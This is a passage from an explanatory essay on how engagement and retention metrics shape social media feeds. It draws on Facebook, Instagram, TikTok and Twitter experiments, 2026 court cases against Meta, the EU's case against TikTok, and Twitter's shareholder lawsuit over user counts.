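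Neither experiment has a published effect on daily users, the number the defence depends on. Cunningham puts the usual long-run gain from engagement ranking at 1% to 9% for daily active users and 10% or more for time spent. Ranking therefore seems to affect how long people stay more than whether they come at all, and the 20% figure overstates its effect on retention.

The experiments also changed more than the use of engagement predictions, because the chronological feed had fewer of the many quality adjustments in Facebook's ordinary feed. The share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, so some people may have left because the posts were worse. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) adds that chronological feeds reward accounts that post constantly. A ranked feed can therefore beat one fairly easily. However, the experiments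 mostly missed an effect that would favour ranking. When users comment less, their friends have less reason to return, but most of those friends were outside the test group.

Facebook's own surveys are a modest test of Stray's argument. In 2018, the company kept some users off the "meaningful social interactions" ranking and compared them with everyone else. The new ranking mainly increased the number of daily users. It also raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, but a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months. Cunningham and colleagues caution that even large ranking changes usually move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations, so the survey could easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

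### Two years with fewer quality adjustments

The best evidence that disappointing posts drive people away comes from Facebook's "minimal integrity holdout", a group of randomly chosen users whose feeds had fewer quality adjustments than normal. The biggest effects came from switching off the penalties for clickbait and for "ad farms", which are websites that exist mainly to show ads. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than users with the normal feed.

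Cunningham and colleagues don't give the size of the later fall, and activity is not quite the same as daily use. But random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differed in some other way, and the result fits other experiments. Cunningham says Facebook also demoted copied posts, posts that beg for likes, and headlines that exaggerate or withhold information. In most cases, tests confirmed that these demotions raised long-run retention. When YouTube tested demoting tabloid videos, the effect reversed in the same way within three months.

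An experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, shows how the reversal can happen. In the experiment, cited in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), Bing deliberately gave people less relevant results. At first people put more effort into rewording their searches, which would look like engagement on many dashboards. But they gradually lost confidence in the site and came back less often.

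### What a two-week test misses

Some invented figures show how a two-week launch test could lead a company to remove a clickbait penalty. Suppose removing the penalty immediately raises activity by 0.5%, because people click on the extra clickbait. Suppose also that their disappointment with it eventually lowers activity by 1%, with half of the remaining loss arriving every six months.

| Time since the change | Gain from extra clicks | Loss from disappointment | Net effect on activity |
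|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | +0.50% | −0.05% | +0.45% |
| 1 month | +0.50% | −0.11% | +0.39% |
| 6 months | +0.50% | −0.50% | 0 |
| 1 year | +0.50% | −0.75% | −0.25% |
| 2 years | +0.50% | −0.94% | −0.44% |

The one-month figure is close to what Facebook saw, but the rest of the curve is a guess. A team that decided after two weeks would launch the change. Adding more users to the test would only make the team more certain of the 0.45% gain. If another team later proposed bringing the penalty back, its test would show a loss, and the team would probably abandon a change that would have helped in the long run.

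Short experiments can underestimate an effect even when it never reverses. Sigerson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, report that a ranking change on social media can take about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on DAU. If the effect approaches its final size smoothly, only about 28% of it is visible after two weeks. A team can correct for this by multiplying the two-week result by about 3.6, but this correction can't show that an early gain will later become a loss.

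The workshop participants largely agreed that reversals are rare, and suspected that published examples overstate the problem because they make better stories. Netflix researchers reviewed 200 tests and found that decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of cases. This is good evidence that short tests work for most product changes, but much weaker evidence about clickbait penalties, because changes to content quality are among the few cases where participants did expect reversals. Facebook's test group was still more active after a month, and even a two-month test might have missed the reversal.

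Short tests also overrepresent heavy users. Someone who opens Facebook twice a month may not appear in a one-week test, though people who are gradually leaving matter a great deal for retention.

Moehring and colleagues point out that companies also reward product teams for short-term gains in use, so a team has little reason to look for a loss that won't appear until next year. The researchers propose requiring platforms to run holdout experiments of at least 12 months, publish the combined results and submit to independent audits. In the invented example, a 12-month experiment would detect the loss, but a six-month one would show no effect. A large platform runs more than 10,000 experiments a year and cannot keep them all going that long, but it can withhold all of a team's changes from one group of users.

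### Fewer notifications

Notifications can raise daily use, since tapping one opens the app. Facebook ran an experiment for more than a year in which it sent only relevant notifications. Sigerson and colleagues report that time spent fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year. A company that judged the change by its early effect on time spent would have rejected it. In the title of the study, which Meta published in 2022, they credit fewer notifications with increasing both satisfaction and app use.

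The likely explanation is that people ignore or switch off notifications that waste their time. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) offers some support from a production experiment. Raising the limit on notifications produced small gains in DAU, but the number of people the platform could still reach seemed to fall, though not by a statistically significant amount. The researchers then trained a system to account for later effects on the user. The best version sent fewer notifications, people opened a larger share of them, and DAU rose.

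Instagram's engineers found another reason to send fewer notifications. A system that targets people who are likely to tap a notification will often choose people who were about to open the app anyway. Suppose one user has a 98% chance of visiting today and a notification raises it to 99%, while another has a 20% chance and a notification raises it to 28%. The first user may tap far more notifications, but a notification to the second is eight times as likely to produce an extra visit. Meta (2022) reported that choosing recipients by how much a notification raised their chance of visiting let Instagram send substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement.

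Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a later system that varies the notifications each person gets. The system also sent fewer notifications and raised engagement rates. The higher rates don't necessarily mean that people engaged more, because sending fewer notifications can raise the share that people open even if they open fewer in total.

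However, annoying people does sometimes increase usage. Sigerson and colleagues cite a Pinterest experiment with badges, the small markers on an app's icon that signal something new. The badges raised DAU by 7% soon after launch, and the effect shrank to 2.5% over more than a year. Companies also have good reason to publicize cases where restraint was profitable, so the published studies probably make such cases look more common than they are.

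A notification can also stop an early measure from predicting a later outcome. One workshop participant described a team that finds, in past experiments, that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. If the team then sent everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 would rise, but people would be no more attached to the app. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law, and it can affect DAU itself, since a ten-second visit to clear a badge counts as much as an hour with friends.

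### How much weight quality earns

A company that cared only about retention would still want to put some weight on quality. In the opening section's example, the correlation with retention was e = 0.4 for engagement and q = 0.2 for quality, and the correlation between engagement and quality was −0.3. Cunningham's formula then gave engagement a weight of 0.51 and quality a weight of 0.35. A post's expected contribution to retention is the sum of its engagement and quality, each multiplied by its weight.

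Now suppose that quality has no correlation with retention, so q = 0. The weights become 0.44 for engagement and 0.13 for quality. Quality still has a positive weight because it helps to interpret engagement. If two posts have the same predicted engagement, more of the lower-quality post's engagement probably comes from a misleading headline and less from anything that will bring the reader back.

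Two invented posts show the difference this makes. The last three columns give each post's expected contribution to retention, in SD.

| Post | Engagement | Quality | Engagement alone | Both signals, q = 0.2 | Both signals, q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading health headline | +2 | −1.5 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Local news report | +1 | +0.5 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

At q = 0.2 the news report moves into first place. At q = 0 the misleading headline stays ahead, but by less than if posts were ranked on engagement alone. The weight on quality stays positive until q falls below −0.12, so a company could have a reason to favour higher-quality posts even if they were slightly worse at bringing people back.

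Cunningham gives two explanations for why Facebook was slow to act on this reasoning. The first is that predicting clicks is a well-defined engineering problem with a record of success, while judging quality is open-ended. The second is that the company was afraid of appearing to take sides. In 2020, News Feed engineers were told to avoid words such as "trust", "quality" and "authority" and to talk only about what users preferred. Leaders may have wanted retention more than engagement, but they were sometimes unwilling to do what would have increased retention.

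### Offensive posts that bring people back

The retention defence works for posts that disappoint the people who click on them, but much less well for what Cunningham calls sensitive content, which includes hate speech, nudity, abuse and hyper-partisan politics. People often engage with these posts without being disappointed, and retention often falls when platforms demote them.

The same formula shows when a company has a commercial reason to demote such posts. Suppose sensitivity replaces quality in the formula, e stays at 0.4, and sensitivity correlates with engagement at 0.3. Sensitivity then gets a negative weight if its correlation with retention is below 0.12, and a positive weight if it is above. With no correlation, the weight is −0.13, so a mild penalty would help the company. With a correlation of 0.2, the weight is +0.09, and a company that cared only about retention would promote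 sensitive posts.

Cunningham's own evidence does not settle which side of that line is typical. He infers from the experiments that sensitive content is good for retention, but the correlation in his table is zero. He also acknowledges that demoting these posts may hurt retention because they are engaging, not because they are sensitive. A heavy penalty could reduce retention in either case. He cites a 2023 academic experiment in which filtering out the most toxic 7% of Facebook content reduced the amount people viewed by 20%, but he finds that result hard to believe, partly because viewing fell by so much more than the share of content removed.

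Platforms penalize sensitive content even when doing so barely affects retention. Cunningham estimates that they often spend around 5% of their total costs on moderation, though its effect on retention is typically closer to 0.1% or less. Some of their leaders feel a duty not to spread harmful posts, and they also face pressure from advertisers, app stores, regulators and their own staff. This is to the companies' credit, but it means that people are protected by this duty and pressure rather than by the pursuit of retention. Someone who enjoys a hateful post and comes back for more is counted as a returning user. The people the post attacks may never see it, and if they suffer for it outside the app, the count will not change.

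### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

The recommender keeps learning while a long experiment runs, which adds a further complication. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports a field experiment from spring 2022 on one of China's largest short-video apps. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. It stopped doing so for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed.

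The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Total use remained about 1% higher for another six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

The researchers' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content for them to discover that they liked it. The reminders produced new data, which changed what the system recommended after the campaign. Games, anime and sports, which appealed to many of the same people as celebrity videos, gained a larger share of recommendations, while cars and books lost some. People also watched more of what the app showed them. Their use of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not affect, stayed the same, so they had probably not become keener on the app in general.

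Random assignment makes the rise in use credible, but the explanation is less certain. The mix of recommendations barely changed. Games gained the most, and their share rose only from 3.92% to about 4.07%. The researchers attribute much of the rest of the rise to better choices within each category, which they infer from how often people watched what they were shown. Only 18.5% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the reminders caused the whole effect, one short video nearly doubled late-night use among the people who saw it only because of the campaign. The researchers cannot fully rule out that the celebrities just worked as advertising.

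The platform started the campaign because it accepted that late nights deprived people of sleep and could eventually drive them away. Judged by use, the campaign was a success, and a believer in the retention defence might say that the platform had learned what its users wanted. But the researchers followed users for about nine weeks, which may have been too short to show whether late nights would drive them away.

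## Instagram and TikTok: time spent as a target

The argument that disappointed users will drift away depends on company leaders looking beyond how much time people spend on the app today. Researchers can use long experiments to test whether that would be a sensible policy, but not to find out what leaders ask of their staff. Some of this has come out in lawsuits over children's use of social media, because plaintiffs can demand internal emails, plans and performance reviews. The plaintiffs' lawyers showed jurors documents that made the companies look bad, but these are still the best evidence outsiders have of a topline metric becoming a goal for staff.

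### From a 12% rise to "milestones"

In February 2026 Mark Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley. She said she became addicted to Instagram as a child and that this contributed to her depression, anxiety and distress about her appearance. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, confronted Zuckerberg with a 2015 email that sought a 12% rise in time spent. Lanier also showed jurors documents about increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, which does not accept users under 13. Zuckerberg said he didn't remember the context of an email from more than ten years ago, according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'*.

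*Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) quotes employees who wrote that Zuckerberg had "decided our top priority for the company in 2017 is teens". A 2018 presentation reported that people who joined Facebook at 11 had nearly four times the long-term retention of people who joined at 20. It suggested that to win with teenagers, "we must bring them in as tweens". Zuckerberg said that the plaintiff's side had misconstrued the presentation and that it might have been about possible services for children under 13.

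The retention figure casts doubt on retention as a sign of satisfaction. Eleven-year-olds may stay because their whole class is on the app or because early habits last, and neither reason would make Facebook four times as good for them. The figure may also help explain why a company would pursue users who bring in little money. Zuckerberg testified that teenagers account for less than 1% of Meta's advertising revenue. That is a fair point about short-term profit, but a user who stays for decades is worth much more than a year of teenage ad views.

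Most of the documents about time spent date from 2017 or 2018, but two important ones are more recent. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) describes "milestones" that projected that daily use of Instagram would rise from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026. In a 2022 performance review, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said his primary goal was to keep the app culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens".

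Six extra minutes a day per user is a 15% increase over three years, or a little under 5% a year. For every billion daily users, it adds 100 million hours a day, twice the reduction Facebook announced to investors in early 2018.

Average minutes per user can also rise because light users leave. Suppose one person uses Instagram for 10 minutes a day and another for 70, so the average is 40. If the first person quits, the average rises to 70. Anyone using minutes per user as a goal would also need to track the number of users.

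### Zuckerberg's defence

Zuckerberg had told Congress that he did not give Instagram's team goals for increasing the time people spend. In court he said that Meta had once set such goals, but that "at some point" he decided against them and told teams to focus on usefulness and value.

He denied that the milestones were an attempt to maximize scrolling. He called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable, and said a technology company has few other ways to measure itself against competitors. On this account, a milestone is a forecast that managers use to check how the business is doing, and no team is responsible for meeting it.

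He justified the proxy with a "basic assumption" that "if something is valuable, then people will do it more", which he distinguished from asking a team to get people to spend a certain amount of time. He also rejected the idea that Meta profits from holding as much attention as possible, arguing that it is bad for the company in the long term if people are unhappy with how they spend their time or use an app more than they want to. Michigan Public quotes him asking why people who were having a bad experience would "keep using the product". He said he did not care about the next quarter or so, and that his "North Star" was for people to get value and have a positive experience.

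Lanier asked whether people also do more of something when they are addicted to it. "I'm not sure what to say to that," Zuckerberg replied. He thought it could be true, but not in this case.

Zuckerberg assumes that people use something more when they find it valuable, which is probably right. But when Meta treats time spent as a proxy for value, it infers value from use. That inference is reliable only if people rarely use something more without getting more out of it.

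Suppose, as an invented example, that Instagram tests 100 changes and 30 of them make the app more valuable. Of those 30, 24 raise time spent, as Zuckerberg would expect. Some of the other 70 also raise it, by making the app harder to put down. If 7 of them do, then 24 of the 31 changes that raise time spent are valuable, or 77%. If 28 do, then 24 of 52 are valuable, or 46%. His assumption holds equally well in both cases, but in the second, a manager who approved every change that raised time spent would be wrong more often than right.

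There is some evidence that he meant what he said. The cut in time spent that Facebook reported for late 2017 was deliberate, and Zuckerberg defended it to investors. A company can also track a number without rewarding anyone for it.

Mosseri's review is harder to explain away as a forecast, because he named time as a measure of his own primary goal, and he ran the whole app. Even if a team below him had an official goal about usefulness, its members would presumably have known what their boss was trying to increase. *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Mosseri testified that it's "not good for the company, over the long run" to profit from decisions that are bad for people's well-being. He may sincerely believe this, but he would have had no way of noticing such a decision from the review.

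### Private accounts and 1.5 million teenagers

A plaintiffs' brief in the federal lawsuits against social media companies, made public in November 2025, describes Meta weighing user numbers against teenagers' safety. According to the brief, Meta researchers recommended in 2019 that teenagers' Instagram accounts be private by default, which would make it harder for strangers to find and contact them. In 2020 the company's growth team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year if it made the change. Meta did not adopt the default that year.

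Meta replied that the brief used cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions to create a deliberately misleading picture, and that the company had spent over a decade listening to parents and making changes to protect teenagers. Meta later made new accounts for users under 16 private by default, in 2021. In 2024 it began moving teenagers who already had accounts to "Teen Accounts", which are also private by default.

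The brief gives one side's account of a long internal discussion, and the estimate does not prove that growth decided the matter. A private account also has a disadvantage for a 15-year-old who wants people to see her drawings. But a count of monthly users falls by the same amount whether a teenager leaves out of boredom or because her posts reach nobody, and it doesn't change when a stranger fails to reach a child. The people arguing for safety had the harder case to make because they had no number comparable to the estimate of 1.5 million.

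### What TikTok's formula counts

TikTok's goals became public through a leak. In December 2021 The New York Times described an internal document, written to explain the recommendation system to employees without technical training, which TikTok confirmed was authentic. The document names more daily active users as the ultimate goal and explains that the system pursues it through two related measures, retention and time spent. It gives this simplified formula for scoring a video:

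score = p(like) × V(like) + p(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + p(play) × V(play)

This is a weighted sum like those at Facebook and X. Each V is a weight, and E(playtime) is the predicted time the user will spend watching. The real formula is more complicated, and TikTok has not published the values.

Playtime differs from the other terms because it keeps growing with each second watched, while a probability can't exceed 1. Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a second of watching is worth 0.05. A video that the user is certain to like gets 1 point for the like, but one that the user watches for 30 seconds gets 1.5 points for playtime, even if the user doesn't tap anything. The feed learns quickly from playtime because every video produces a viewing time, while few produce a like. A user who can't look away from a subject can therefore teach the system to show more of it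 just by watching.

A simple example shows how quickly that could happen. Suppose 5% of a girl's feed is about sadness, and she watches those videos for 20 seconds on average and everything else for 10. If the app divides each new batch of videos among subjects in proportion to how long she watched each subject in the last batch, the ratio of sad videos to others doubles every round, whether or not she wanted to see them. After four rounds it has gone from 1:19 to 16:19, and sad videos make up 46% of her feed. TikTok deliberately mixes in other subjects, which would slow the process down.

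### A reminder that saved a minute and a half

TikTok also built a tool to help teenagers stop. Since 2023, users under 18 have had a default limit of 60 minutes a day, after which the app asks for a passcode to continue. According to Kentucky's complaint against TikTok, the tool reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107 in an experiment. Those passages of the complaint were blacked out, but Kentucky Public Radio found in October 2024 that it could still read them.

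That is a fall of 1.4%, and it left the average teenager 47 minutes over the limit. A prompt that users can dismiss gives them little protection from a feed they can hardly stop watching, as one would expect from the model of a user with a reflective and an impulsive self.

According to the passages, one of TikTok's measures of success for the tool was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". A project manager also wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." TikTok may have had several reasons for launching the tool, and we can't infer from one manager's message what everyone at the company wanted. TikTok said the complaint cherry-picked misleading quotes and took outdated documents out of context. It pointed to its voluntary safety features, including the default limit. It also said it was irresponsible to publish material under a court seal.

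Instagram's "Take a Break", which nudged teenagers to close the app, seems to have fared similarly. Lawyers for several US states accused Mosseri of promoting it publicly even though very few teenagers used it, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*.

### The EU's case against TikTok

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable measures to reduce them. On 6 February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken this law through the design of its app, which uses infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had not adequately assessed how these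 features could harm users' physical and mental well-being.

The Commission thinks a constant supply of new videos can put people into "autopilot mode". PocketGamer.biz's *European Commission finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* notes that investigators were also concerned about how much minors use the app at night and how often people reopen it. The Commission treats frequent reopening as a possible warning sign, though a company tracking retention would normally count it as good news.

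It considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. It suggested that TikTok could disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and change its recommender.

A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said the company would challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The maximum fine is 6% of global annual turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, so the maximum could be about $11 billion.

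The Commission issued further preliminary findings, on the protection of minors, in July. On 6 November it added one about "rabbit holes", the repeated recommendation of similar videos on subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission explained that the more a user watches or likes one type of content, the more of it the algorithm recommends (The Brussels Times, *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks*, 2026), which is essentially the loop described above. Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026) points out that the finding matters for other large platforms with similar feeds.

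The Commission has not fined TikTok for addictive design or ordered it to change its feed. A preliminary finding is closer to a charge than a conviction, and TikTok may respond before any final decision. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counts the November announcement as the fifth preliminary finding against the company. It criticizes the lack of far-reaching consequences so far, even though the Commission could already intervene.

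### Two verdicts in two days

US courts moved faster. On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for endangering children and misleading users about the safety of its platforms, and the company was penalized $375 million (Leib, 2026, *Meta hit with $375 million verdict in New Mexico child safety case*). The state's attorney general called it the first time a state had held a big technology company to account over children's safety. The case was largely about sexual predators and what Meta told the public about them, so it has less to do with time spent.

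The next day, the Los Angeles jury in Kaley's case found Meta and YouTube liable for harming her through the design of their services and awarded $6 million. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled with her on undisclosed terms shortly before the trial. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict on 9 June, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Meta and YouTube had both appealed by mid-July, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

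Six million dollars is a trivial sum for either company. The case mattered because the court had selected it as a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what similar claims are worth. Families and school districts had filed about 1,600 such claims. Kaley's lawyers also got around Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for what users post, by arguing that the apps themselves were defective products.

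### A legal limit on minutes

In August, a group of states took Meta to trial in federal court in Oakland, California. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company had put profits ahead of safety by focusing on how often and how long people used its products. He said Meta makes no money from people who put the product down, according to the Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

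On 26 August, in the second week of the trial, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal within hours, after a hearing where she pressed the lawyers on its details. Texas made a separate deal for more than $1 billion, which is why some reports give a total of $18 billion. New Mexico and Florida did not join the main settlement.

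Unlike most regulation of social media, several of the terms limit the metric itself. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the main ones for users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day, which JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) says covers Facebook and Instagram combined
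- no access between midnight and 6 a.m.
- no notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., or from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. during the school year
- no counts of likes or reactions
- the option of a feed that is not personalized

The Associated Press also mentions pauses during use and describes the daily limit as a "hard cap". Teenagers cannot lift the cap themselves, but a parent can lift both the limit and the overnight block. This is still a large change from TikTok's tool, which leaves the decision to the person who is having trouble stopping. The notification rule leaves Meta only eight hours on a school day to send teenagers notifications that draw them back to the app.

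Unlike a reminder, a cap affects only the heaviest users. The following example uses ten invented teenagers and assumes that no parent lifts the limit and nobody gets around it.

| Teenagers | Minutes a day now | Two-hour limit | One-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five light users | 20 each | 20 | 20 |
| Three moderate users | 60 each | 60 | 60 |
| One heavy user | 150 | 120 | 60 |
| One very heavy user | 300 | 120 | 60 |
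| Average | 73 | 52 | 40 |

The two-hour limit affects only two out of ten teenagers, but it cuts average time spent by 29%. It also limits the heaviest use, where minutes are least likely to indicate value. According to her lawyer, Kaley's highest recorded use of Instagram was 16 hours in one day.

The cap also partly changes Meta's incentives. Once a teenager reaches two hours, a more compelling feed gains Meta nothing more that day, but below that limit Meta has as much reason as before to turn a 20-minute user into a 60-minute one. The settlement also leaves most of the feed ranking unchanged. Béjar told Ortutay and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*, that the agreement lets Meta define harm. He compared it to allowing someone two hours of cigarettes a day. He also expected teenagers to be distressed when the limit cut them off, because the design would leave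 them craving more.

A teenager who runs out of time on Instagram can open TikTok or YouTube, so the settlement makes its limits and payments depend on competitors. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit drops to one hour and the overnight block grows to cover 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta must pay the main group of states between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion. India Currents reports that Meta will release about 30% of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and pay a matching sum. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said that success "depends on all other social media platforms following Meta's lead", which is probably true, though it also suits Meta to say so.

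According to CyberInsider, most of the terms last ten years, but Meta has initially committed to the daily limit and the overnight block for five. The terms apply only in the United States. The maximum payment, spread over ten years, is $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. If Zuckerberg's figure for teenagers' share of advertising is right, that is nearly as much as Meta earns from ads shown to teenagers in a year. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR that the sum was "not exactly pocket change, but it's hardly a body blow".

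### Whether heavy use is addiction, and whether it harms

Researchers still disagree about much of what the juries heard. Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist who testified for Kaley, said that social media addiction was rising very fast among young people and that the apps' features exploit vulnerabilities in developing brains. Other expert witnesses described studies that link regular use to worsening depression, anxiety and body image. Lanier produced an internal Meta document that referred to "known negative effects" of more screen time, including disrupted sleep.

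Mosseri told the jury that he did not believe people could be clinically addicted to social media. Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, takes a position between his and Lembke's. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), by Mike Masnick, who opposes the verdicts, quotes her summary of the debate. In her view, compulsive use shares some features with addiction, such as loss of control and continued use despite harm. But the evidence for true neurological dependency is weak and relies on self-reports, and many heavy users have no clinical impairment beyond problems they already had. Nesi thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people but not for the vast majority. She adds that keeping the word for severe cases strengthens the argument for holding platforms accountable.

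On harm, Zuckerberg cited a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. He said it found no evidence that social media worsens young people's mental health. The report concluded more narrowly that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health at the population level. Some teenagers could be harmed even if the average effect were zero. For example, if 5% of teenagers lost half a standard deviation of well-being and everyone else gained 0.026 standard deviations, the average effect would be about zero. A correlation between heavy use and depression doesn't prove harm either, since unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones for comfort. Meta and YouTube made that argument about Kaley, pointing to medical records that described a turbulent home life.

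The jury rejected that argument, but only as it applied to her. A civil jury decides whether a claim is more likely true than not, based on the evidence presented at trial. Its verdict does not establish how many other people the apps have harmed, and an appeals court may still overturn it.

The settlement proves even less about harm, because Meta denied the states' allegations and no jury ruled on them. Meta had said in a court filing that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure legal experts thought unlikely, if not impossible. But the $17.1 billion settlement is only 1.2% of that, and a company might well pay it to remove a small risk of ruin, even if it believed it had done nothing wrong. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* explains that the deal also leaves the personal-injury and school-district lawsuits open.

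Time spent can be a poor proxy even if Mosseri is right about addiction, because people can regret an hour of scrolling without having a disorder.

The settlement may eventually produce better evidence on harm than either jury heard. It sets up an independent research foundation, which Meta will give data from users who agree to share it. Those users will not be typical, but because Americans lose the two-hour cap when they turn 18, researchers could compare users just below and just above that age, who should otherwise be much alike. If sleep and mood get noticeably worse after 18 in the US but not in countries without the cap, that would be evidence that the extra time is harmful.

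## Twitter's user counts and its shareholders

Managers at Instagram could plan for 46 minutes a day because they could see how long people stayed on the app. Shareholders see only what a company publishes each quarter, which for most social platforms has meant revenue, profit and a count of active users. Twitter's shares traded publicly from 2013 to 2022, and the company changed its published measures more than once in that time. A lawsuit over what it left out in 2015 cost it $809.5 million.

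A share is a claim on profits that may be years away. A young platform often has no profits yet, so investors estimate how many people will eventually use it and how much money each will bring in. Suppose they expect a platform to reach 600 million users who each bring in $10 a year. If its annual costs are $3 billion, its expected profit is $3 billion a year. If investors decide after a bad quarter that the platform will stop at 400 million users, and costs stay the same, the expected profit falls to $1 billion. A one-third drop in expected users has cut expected profit by two-thirds, even though this year's revenue hasn't changed.

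Twitter was in roughly this position in 2014. Griffith (2014) reported in *What users?* that its losses were growing and that its shares had fallen 37% that year, while Facebook's had risen 35%. Good user figures could still raise the price sharply. Ortutay describes the shares jumping 30% one day in July after Twitter reported better results than expected and 24% more monthly users than a year earlier.

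But investors also cared about revenue. Fortune (2015) reported that Twitter's shares rose 12% in after-hours trading in February 2015 because revenue had nearly doubled to $479 million. The company had lost nearly $125 million that quarter and added only 4 million monthly users.

### What a monthly count leaves out

Someone who opens Twitter once a month adds as much to monthly active users (MAU) as someone who reads it every morning. If 100 million people each visit a platform once a month, it has about 3 million visitors on an average day. A platform that 50 million people visit every day has far more daily visitors but only half the MAU. *Shenwick, et al v. Twitter, Inc. et al* (Tigar, 2017), a ruling on the shareholders' lawsuit, quotes the analyst Jan Dawson's opinion that using an app every 30 days is little different from never using it.

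Twitter's count also included some activity by machines. Apps made by other companies contacted its servers automatically, and Twitter counted people who had these apps as active even if they didn't look at a tweet. According to the shareholders, Twitter lost 3 million users because an iPhone update in late 2014 changed this behaviour, nearly as many as it gained that quarter.

### From the analyst day to July 2015

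Twitter's published measure of engagement was "timeline views", a proxy for how much content people looked at. In mid-2014 Twitter reported that timeline views were falling and said this was because product changes were helping people reach content more efficiently. That is plausible, since a person who finds the right tweet quickly has less reason to keep looking.

On 12 November 2014, Twitter held a seven-hour meeting for analysts. Dick Costolo, the chief executive, and Anthony Noto, the chief financial officer, projected that monthly users would grow from 284 million to over 550 million "in the intermediate term", according to the original complaint on Docket Alarm, and to over a billion in the longer term. Reaching 550 million would have taken more than five years at Twitter's 2014 pace of 47 million new users a year, and more than 16 years at the pace of that year's last quarter, when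 it added 4 million.

The executives also asked analysts to look beyond the 284 million to a wider audience of 500 million, which included people who saw tweets around the web without logging in. They announced that Twitter would replace timeline views with DAU and the ratio of DAU to MAU, according to a case summary by the law firm Goodwin. In Twitter's top 20 markets, which had 80% of its users and 90% of its revenue, that ratio was 48%. Raising it to 51% could bring in another $500 million.

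At Twitter's size then, three percentage points meant about 6.8 million more people on an average day, so $500 million a year came to $73 for each of them. Twitter's revenue forecast for 2015 came to only about $19 for each existing daily user in those markets. The $500 million estimate must therefore have been based on a larger Twitter or one that made far more from each visit.

Former employees later said daily active users (DAU) became the main measure of engagement inside the company. Investors heard much less about them. Asked in February whether engagement was improving, Noto said there was "no one metric to share". The annual report filed in March still listed timeline views among Twitter's key metrics and did not mention DAU. The table combines figures from Tigar, Goodwin, Fortune and the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse.

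| Date | Monthly users | What executives said about the ratio of daily to monthly users | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2014 | 284 million | 48% in the top 20 markets | Up 6% |
| 5 February 2015 | 288 million | "50% plus" in "more mature markets" | Up 12% after hours |
| 28 April 2015 | 302 million | Similar to November, market by market | Down 18%, then nearly 9% the next day |
| 28 July 2015 | 2 million more than in April | Down to 44% | Down nearly 15% the next day |

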